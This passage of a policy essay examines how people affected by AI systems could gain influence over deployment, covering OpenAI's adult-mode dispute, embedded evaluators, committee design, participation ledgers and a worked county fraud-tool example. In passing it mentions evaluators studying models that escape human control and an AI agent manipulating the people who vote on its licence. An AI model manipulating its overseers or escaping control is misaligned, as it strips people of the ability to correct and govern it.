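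OpenAI set up its council on well-being in October 2025. The council followed a backlash over the first known case of a child's suicide linked to ChatGPT, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's own mental health experts unanimously opposed "naughty" ChatGPT launch*, a digest of an Ars Technica article. OpenAI announced the council on the same day that its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" that would allow erotica. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Altman defended that decision by writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world".

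In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on adult mode, and the members unanimously opposed it. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get access to adult mode, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI still planned to go ahead, although its system for detecting users' ages was making too many errors. By late March it had backed away from the plan. Analysts quoted in Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) pointed to public pressure over child safety and the company's wish not to alarm investors.

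OpenAI's adult mode is the only case where a survey and a council gave opposite advice on the same product. Survey participants supported erotica for adults, and OpenAI promised it within two months. It backed down within three months of the council opposing the plan. It is unclear how much either group influenced these decisions, because OpenAI had favoured the idea before the survey and the council was only one of several pressures against it.

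The survey participants and the council had also considered different things. OpenAI admits that the participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional dependence, the council's main objections. The council was thinking about vulnerable people, but OpenAI had chosen its members for their expertise rather than as bereaved parents or teenage users.

### Why companies keep the final say

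The company could refuse the advice in all these cases. The cases differ more in who set the question and in whether anyone could discuss if the company should release a product, and on what terms.

| Trial or council | Who set the question | Result | Was deployment open to discussion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Researchers; participants added rules | A research model, and one principle in a product | No |
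| OpenAI's 2025 survey | OpenAI | Clarifications accepted, larger changes refused or delayed | No |
| *CoVal* | OpenAI, with criteria from participants | A public dataset | No |
| Meta's 2023 forum | Meta and Stanford | No clear effect on a product | No |
| Google's council | Google | Dissolved before meeting | It never met |
| Axon's ethics board | Mostly Axon | Advice followed on face recognition, defied on drones | Yes |
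| OpenAI's well-being council | OpenAI | Advice resisted; OpenAI later retreated | Yes, after the announcement |

OpenAI gives several reasons for keeping the decision for itself. Its reviewers had to consider risks that participants could not see in a single conversation, such as someone using a permissive rule to manipulate millions of voters. They also had to judge whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent and whether a rule would work in practice. Participants had judged each answer separately, without weighing one principle against another. OpenAI concluded that larger changes needed more deliberation and expert advice.

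The argument is strongest for tailored political content. A survey of what people want from a chatbot can easily overlook the people who would receive manipulative messages, because they are not the ones requesting them. A company that followed every majority preference could seriously harm people outside the conversation.

But participants lacked this information partly because OpenAI did not provide it. The company could have explained the risk of mass persuasion, let participants question experts, as Meta's forum did, and then asked them again. OpenAI also has its own interest in how much its chatbot will do. Its stated reasons justify checking the public's advice for dangers, but they do not explain why only the company should do the checking.

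### What outside evaluators gained

In late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI gave a different group of outsiders, independent evaluators, much more access. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI named four organisations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that would work inside the company within agreed limits. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

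These evaluators cannot stop a release, so they too are advisers. They do have a close view of the systems and a way to publish findings that the company dislikes, which New York's task force and Oakland's commission struggled to get or never had. They were chosen for technical skill, and they usually study dangerous abilities and models that escape human control. An evaluator could study how a model treats benefit claimants if its agreement allowed this, but the claimants would not have chosen the evaluator or the question.

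Affected people have gained nothing comparable. The closest they have is the data from the public trials, which Anthropic's researchers and OpenAI both released. A patients' group could use it to check how participants voted or what they wrote. If the group suspects that a chatbot is giving dangerous advice, it still has to test the product from outside, with the same access as any other customer.

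## Designs that would give affected people influence

A patients' group that finds dangerous advice in a chatbot can publish its results, but it cannot make the developer respond. Most advisory committees have similarly been unable to make the agencies they advise respond. Legislators and agencies could change this through about nine design choices, most of which address failures that real committees have had. The choices work best together, since a right to see documents is little use to a member who can't afford to attend meetings.

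### Who picks the members, and how many seats they get

When officials choose their own advisers, they can choose people who already agree with them, as Tommy Thompson did with the committee on lead poisoning. Officials could instead draw members by lot or let constituencies such as tenants' unions choose their own representatives.

When organized groups choose their own representatives, they tend to send people who know the subject and are accountable to the group. But most rejected tenants belong to no association. A lottery can reach them, although it is expensive to run well, and a draw from the general population will mostly miss a small affected group. An agency can avoid this problem if it has a list of everyone its system scores and draws from that instead. A benefits office could draw from its own claimants, but nobody has a list of all the applicants rejected by private landlords'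 software.

The French climate convention suggests that time and expert help can give people chosen by lottery much of the knowledge that critics say they would need to be useful. A harder problem is that many people decline to serve, and those who accept may differ from those who refuse. Filling most seats by lottery and a few by nomination would limit the weaknesses of each method.

The number of seats matters because a lone member seldom decides a vote. More seats for affected people leave fewer for specialists, which could make the advice less technically sound, but specialists can testify and check the figures without a vote. Affected people may not need a majority to block a system. If a panel of nine needs six votes to approve one, any four members can stop it. The rules should also define these seats by experience of the system, such as having had a benefit claim delayed by a fraud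 check. Health centre boards show that "patient" is too broad a category, because it includes people such as retired bankers.

### Pay, staff and information

Unpaid service favours people whose employers pay them to attend. A daily fee and help with childcare would let an hourly worker serve, though the fee may count as income and reduce the benefits of members who claim them, unless the law exempts it. Paid members might also avoid offending whoever pays them, which is a reason to fix the fee in advance and keep the agency from controlling it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an independent body to examine who controls leading AI companies. A pooled levy on AI laboratories and large investors, administered at arm's length, would fund its members' pay.

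Oakland's volunteer commissioners had no full-time staff and struggled to get police records. An analyst working for the committee could read a vendor's test report and tell members what it left out. Without their own analyst, members depend on the agency for an account of its own system, even if the agency already employs people to review such reports.

New York's task force saw only four of the city's systems. The best time to secure information about a system is before an agency signs the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale. Few governments seem to do this. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (2026), a notice from NASPO, the association of state procurement officials, warns that state and local AI contracts "overwhelmingly lack provisions for transparency, fairness, and accountability".

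GSA has drafted a stronger clause for federal contracts. It would require contractors to disclose every AI system they used to perform a contract, according to the legal news site JD Supra, and to report incidents within 72 hours, according to LexBlog, a network of law blogs. The disclosures would go to the government, so a committee would still need its own right to see them.

New York's officials worried about trade secrets and about people gaming the systems. Both concerns are reasonable for source code and exact scoring weights, but much weaker for error rates, the list of records a system uses and the wording of its letters. The committee's analyst could inspect the code and weights under a confidentiality agreement.

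Skilled labour may be the larger cost. In 2023 California's legislature ordered an inventory of the high-risk automated systems that state agencies used. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, treats the result as a warning that transparency rules depend on technical staff to carry them out.

### Earlier involvement and a duty to respond

If affected people are involved before an agency buys a system, or before a developer trains one, the system can still be rejected, though involving them this early slows the start. In Detroit, the police had already signed their contract for facial recognition when opponents got a hearing. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) says too many leaders turn to how they will implement AI before deciding whether a system is appropriate to use at all.

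It also requires people to judge something that does not exist yet, and New York's forums suggested that abstract discussion yields little. An agency can show people something more concrete, such as another city's results with the same tool or a mock-up of the letter a claimant would receive.

A duty to respond would require an agency to explain by a deadline why it accepted or rejected each recommendation in a committee's report. TSA, the airport security agency, already has such a deadline for its aviation committee. The duty is one of the easiest reforms to adopt, but critics can fairly predict that officials will answer with boilerplate. TSA's record suggests that the duty also doesn't ensure prompt action, because the agency accepted most of its committee's advice long before carrying it out. A better rule would make officials name the text or setting they had changed, keep reporting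 until they finished, and bar them from launching the system if they missed the deadline.

### A right to sue

Some duties bind an agency but give no one outside it a way to enforce them. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council and analysed 49 governance documents from 19 states. A North Carolina document directs the state's agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but also states that it creates no enforceable right.

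Such duties can also disappear quickly. A 2024 federal memorandum provided for notice, an opt-out, human review and appeal, but its April 2025 replacement dropped the notice and the opt-out. Gaikwad and colleagues warn of "legitimacy before protection", in which publishing inventories and plans earns a government trust before anyone can challenge a decision. They offer this as a risk to test and have not shown that it has happened.

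A right to sue would let people enforce requirements for notice, access to records or a reply. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) note in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* that the Constitution often requires a way to challenge official decisions about individuals, and that these challenges can reveal systemic errors. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and they may make officials more guarded.

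Lawsuits by individual patients are poorly suited to some harms. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification Offers a Human-Centered Path for AI in Medicaid* points out that civil rights enforcement relies largely on individual complaints, while harm from algorithms often shows up only in population-wide statistics. Legislators could also let the committee or a legal aid group sue, using data that no single patient has. They could limit these suits to procedural duties so that judges would not have to decide which policy was best.

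### Power to stop a system, and protection from dismissal

A committee that can delay or refuse deployment does not have to rely on officials' goodwill. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, designed a formal version for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. People who want the agent to run and people who want it stopped each spend credits. Each side's support is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

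support = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Five supporters who contribute 4 credits each have a combined score of 100, because the square root of each contribution is 2, the five roots add up to 10, and 10 squared is 100. The same calculation gives one objector who contributes 36 credits a score of only 36. The agent can therefore run, even though the objector contributed more than the supporters' total of 20. An agent can start only if its supporters lead by a set margin, and it stops if their lead later falls below a second, lower margin. An approved agent receives a temporary licence that gives it computing power, up to a safety limit that no amount of support can raise.

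The formula reduces the influence of wealth, but also that of small groups. If 100 people who benefit from an agent give one credit each, the formula scores their support at 10,000. Ten people harmed by the agent would have to give 100 credits each to match that. A few wrongly accused claimants could easily lose to a large, mildly satisfied majority. Chandra and colleagues restrict the design to cases with an identifiable community and reversible harm, and say the main unsolved problem is an agent that manipulates the people voting on it.

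A temporary veto would be simpler. The committee could stop a system for a fixed period, and elected officials could then publicly override the veto. This gives affected people less power, but it addresses the complaint that an unelected panel should not overrule elected officials.

Members will hesitate to use any such power if officials can dismiss them for it, as they dismissed the whole vaccine committee in 2025. *Who Can Say No?* suggests fixed three-year terms, with removal only by a majority of the other members. But members may protect an idle or dishonest colleague, so an outside official might need to judge cases of absence or undisclosed payments. Protecting members can also keep a useless committee going, so the same proposal would dissolve the body after two years if no laboratory or investment fund had taken part.

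### Representatives for people subject to AI decisions

In *The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Lenhart (2026) proposes that federal agencies recruit "decision subjects", the people about whom an AI system makes decisions. Lenhart models the proposal on the FDA's patient representative programme, which grew out of AIDS activism. The first representative joined an FDA advisory committee in 1993, and there are now more than 200. The FDA trains them, appoints them as special government employees and covers their travel and lost salary.

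Lenhart matches the patients' tasks to decisions about AI. Patients advise on how much risk a drug may carry, so decision subjects could advise on acceptable error rates. Patients also help define an adverse event and choose which outcomes a trial should measure, so decision subjects could help define an AI incident and choose the tests a system must pass.

The memo recommends three first steps. GSA would consult representatives when it buys AI systems that make important decisions about people. NIST would involve them in drafting standards for particular uses, such as hiring. Congress would add similar programmes to its AI bills. GSA already requires extra testing, human review and continuous monitoring for the face-matching software on Login.gov, the government's sign-in service. Someone locked out of an account by that software could help decide what to test.

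The proposal is strong on recruitment, training and pay, but weaker on what happens to the advice. Its model bill tells agencies to develop ways of seeking decision subjects' views but does not require agencies to reply. Lenhart acknowledges that patients who advise the FDA have complained of not knowing what effect they have, and wants any pilot to measure its effect on final decisions. Measuring this would be valuable because the patient representatives on Medicare's committee voted much as its experts did. Recruitment may be harder than at the FDA, since patients generally know they are taking a drug but a job applicant may not know that software rejected her.

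### A ledger of what became of people's input

Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, addresses the missing reply with a "participation ledger", a database that links what people contributed to what developers changed, and to a test of whether the change worked. The ledger has seven kinds of record. The examples come from Mushkani's illustration of a city that uses AI images to consult residents about a waterfront.

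| Record | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Someone's input, with the terms of consent and pay | Residents notice that the images leave out wheelchair-accessible paths |
| Change | What developers altered, and the input that prompted it | A new template requires ramps and continuous paths |
| Artifact | A specific version of a model, dataset or policy | Version 1 of the image model |
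| Test | A repeatable check based on the concern | Fixed prompts, scored by the residents' criteria |
| Evaluation run | One version's result on the test | Version 1 passes and version 2 fails |
| Voucher | A community representative's order to limit or pause a function | Image generation stops until the tool passes again |
| Credit | Recognition or payment when earlier input proves useful | The residents behind the test get credit for catching the failure |

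In a sample entry, a resident identified only as P12 received 50 Canadian dollars for a prompt and agreed that it could be used in research and design and kept for three years. Each entry also carries a digital fingerprint so that an auditor can detect later edits.

A dated complaint, a change that cites it, and a test run before and after the change would together be unusually good evidence of influence. But developers write their own entries, so they could credit residents with a change they had already planned, or leave out the complaints they ignored. A voucher can't stop anything unless the buyer controls the system's releases or has a contract that lets it order a pause. Mushkani therefore drafted a procurement clause under which a supplier breaches its contract if it delivers a new release without the ledger records. A record of who complained could also expose people to retaliation,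 so the design allows pseudonyms.

Mushkani looked for the same information in the public documents of four urban AI projects, including several that Mushkani had worked on. None fully documented the links between contributions and changes, and only one gave its terms of payment. This is reasonable evidence that better records are needed, but nobody has shown that the ledger meets that need. Mushkani checked that the data format works but did not test the ledger in a live public service.

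### Paid steering bodies with authority over thresholds

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further, proposing to give affected people authority. High-risk deployments would have "compensated community steering bodies", and affected groups would control what evaluators prioritise and the thresholds a system must meet before deployment. Contracts, procurement rules or regulation would make this enforceable.

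The proposal is one paragraph in an appendix and does not specify who would sit on these bodies, how they would vote or who would win a dispute with the developer. The rest of the paper is about how average scores hide legitimate disagreement between groups. In its pilot, four AI models handled such conflicts or gaps in information properly in only 13.7 per cent of 364 answers. The models were fairly old by late 2026, and the result is stronger evidence for better testing than for steering bodies.

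Handing over thresholds still makes sense, because setting one involves a value judgement as well as technical facts. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which applies voting theory to AI, suggests using the median of members' choices. Suppose nine members each name the highest percentage of honest claimants that a fraud tool may flag: 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 8, 10, 10 and 20. The median is 5 and the average is about 7. If the last member says 100 instead of 20, the average rises to 16, but the median stays at 5. Members therefore gain little by exaggerating.

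### The constitutional limit on binding power

A federal steering body with power to make final decisions would raise a constitutional problem about how its members are chosen. Someone who holds a continuing federal post and exercises significant legal power is generally an "officer of the United States". The President must nominate principal officers, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may let the President, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers, whom a Senate-confirmed official supervises. Members of a purely advisory committee are not officers, so a union or a lottery can choose them.

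In 2025, the Supreme Court applied these rules to the Preventive Services Task Force, whose 16 volunteer members grade health services such as cancer screening. Its grades were only advice until 2010, when the Affordable Care Act required most insurers to cover services graded A or B at no charge to patients. Braidwood Management, a Texas employer that objected to the coverage rules, argued that the members had become principal officers and that their appointments were invalid without Senate confirmation.

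In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that members of the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force were inferior officers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court's Appointments Clause Ruling Preserves ACA Preventive-Services Coverage Requirements* (2025) explains. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that they had this status because the health secretary could dismiss them at will and could block their grade for a service during the year or more before insurers had to act on it.

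Congress had called the members "independent", but Kavanaugh held that this word did not protect them from dismissal and that such protection would require "very clear and explicit language". The Regulatory Review's *The Price of Preserving Preventive Services Coverage* (2025) called the decision a victory for more than 150 million privately insured people. They kept their free screenings, but the court's reasoning confirmed that a politician controls the panel.

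A federal panel of claimants chosen by lot therefore probably could not have the final say over an AI system. A department head might appoint the people selected, if Congress allowed it. Congress could perhaps also protect them from dismissal as long as a senior official could review their decisions, because the Court noted that it had treated patent judges in that position as inferior officers. Other disputes about the President's power to remove officials could rule out that protection.

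Several useful powers remain available without giving a panel the last word:

- By statute, Congress can reserve seats, fund staff, make an agency consult a committee and wait for its advice, and require a reasoned reply. It can also let properly appointed members make a recommendation that takes effect unless a senior official blocks it, as the health panel's grades do.
- By contract, an agency can make a vendor hand over records, repeat the affected people's tests with each update and suspend a system that fails them. A federal agency would be safest if one of its officials kept the power to override the suspension, with published reasons.
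- Through procurement, an agency can ask affected people what a system must do before it invites bids, and can refuse to accept or pay for one that falls short.

The appointments rule covers only federal officers. States and counties have more freedom, though state constitutions may limit the powers that elected officials can delegate.

### A county fraud tool, worked through

Suppose a county wants an AI tool to rank benefit claims for fraud checks. The county receives 10,000 claims a year, of which 300 are fraudulent. It now checks 1,000 at random and finds about 30 frauds. All figures in this example are invented. The vendor tested the tool on past claims and got these results.

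| Highest-ranked claims checked | Frauds found | Honest claimants checked | Honest share of those checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 140 | 360 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 80% |
| 2,000 | 250 | 1,750 | 88% |

The tool is clearly better than random checks. But raising the number of checks from 500 to 1,000 catches 60 more frauds and delays 440 more honest claimants, or about seven for each extra fraud caught. Raising it from 1,000 to 2,000 delays 19 honest claimants for each extra fraud caught. A statistician can produce the table, but has no special authority on how many families should wait for their rent money to catch one more fraud.

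The county sets up a nine-member panel by ordinance. It draws five members by lot from recent claimants, and two of the five must be people whom an earlier fraud check delayed and then cleared. The legal aid office, the caseworkers' union and the county auditor nominate one member each, and a local university supplies a statistician. Members serve two-year terms, and the county can remove them only for listed kinds of misconduct.

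Paying the members $250 a day each for 16 days a year costs $36,000. An analyst for the panel adds $120,000, bringing the total to about $16 a claim. That may be too much for a small county. In guidance on buying AI, the National Academies note that state and local leaders already face limited resources and workforce gaps. Neighbouring counties could share a panel.

The panel starts work before the county invites bids. It sees the department's reasons for wanting a tool, the alternatives, the records the tool would use and a draft of the letter to claimants. Later it gets the contract, error rates for different groups of claimants, and quarterly figures on complaints and cleared cases. Only the analyst sees the exact scoring weights, so nobody can use them to disguise a false claim.

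Members can delay or stop the tool at three points. The county cannot invite bids until the panel reports or 60 days pass. Before launch, the contract bars the county from using the tool unless it meets thresholds that the members set by taking the median of their answers. After launch, the panel can order a pause if the tool breaches a threshold for a whole quarter or if the vendor hides an incident. The county then goes back to random checks and keeps paying benefits while it investigates.

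If the department disagrees, it has 30 days to answer each point in writing. It can then ask the elected county council to override the panel, and the tool stays off until the council votes. An override needs a recorded public vote with published reasons, and it expires after six months. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes a similar division of roles for cities, in which a residents' group recommends a pause or closure, a council committee authorises high-impact uses, and an independent office hears appeals.

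Individual claimants also get notice that the tool selected them and a review by a person. They or the legal aid office can sue if the county skips a step. Federal law seems unlikely to block this design for now, because the proposals Gaikwad and colleagues reviewed for overriding state AI laws focus on AI development and exempt purchases by state governments.

The design makes ignoring the panel slow and public, but a determined council can still get the tool, and a later council can repeal the ordinance. Nobody has tested this combination of rules, so the county should also make the panel's influence measurable. The department could file a dated plan before the panel first meets, and an auditor could later compare it with what the county did.

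### Objections to participation itself

Five claimants cannot represent everyone who claims benefits. If a fault in the tool affects 5 per cent of claimants, there is a 77 per cent chance that none of five claimants chosen at random will have experienced it. Lenhart replies that FDA patient representatives often take part in online communities and bring other patients' experience to the role. That helps, but a panel also needs complaint data and the power to invite people whose problems its members do not share. Its approval should never be treated as the consent of all claimants.

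Committed advocates could also capture the seats, or companies could fund the groups that nominate members. Lotteries, short terms and disclosure of funding reduce these risks. Chandra and colleagues also require a minimum level of support before an agent can run, so that a handful of people cannot authorise it. Excluding advocates altogether would be a mistake, because AIDS activists changed drug trials by becoming experts. Officials would probably find it easier to steer a panel of newcomers with no experienced ally.

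Delay can also harm people. In the county example, the tool would find 170 more frauds a year than random checks do, so a 60-day wait means about 28 fewer frauds detected. It also leaves more honest claimants facing pointless checks. Delaying a tool that detects cancer could lead to deaths. Deadlines limit the damage, and where a tool's harm is reversible, an agency could start a small trial while the panel works. Affected people sometimes want faster action themselves, as many AIDS activists did when they fought for quicker access to drugs.

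General-purpose models are the hardest case, because they affect nearly everyone and there is no list of claimants to draw from. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* argues that each use of an AI system needs separate authorisation, because people often repurpose these systems. This makes many deployment decisions manageable, because a specific group could judge each use, such as claimants for a fraud tool built on a general model or patients for a medical tool.

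It does not settle the alignment decisions that a developer makes once for all uses, such as how readily a model discusses suicide. A large minipublic drawn from several countries could advise on these, with extra places for people at particular risk, such as survivors of suicide attempts. Its members would still be a tiny sample of the people affected, and a developer would need a legal or contractual reason to follow their advice. A minipublic would also be the wrong body to accept a risk of irreversible catastrophe on everyone's behalf. Chandra and colleagues exclude such risks from their design and leave them to an independently certified safety limit. Elected governments have a better claim than any panel to decide how strict that limit should be.
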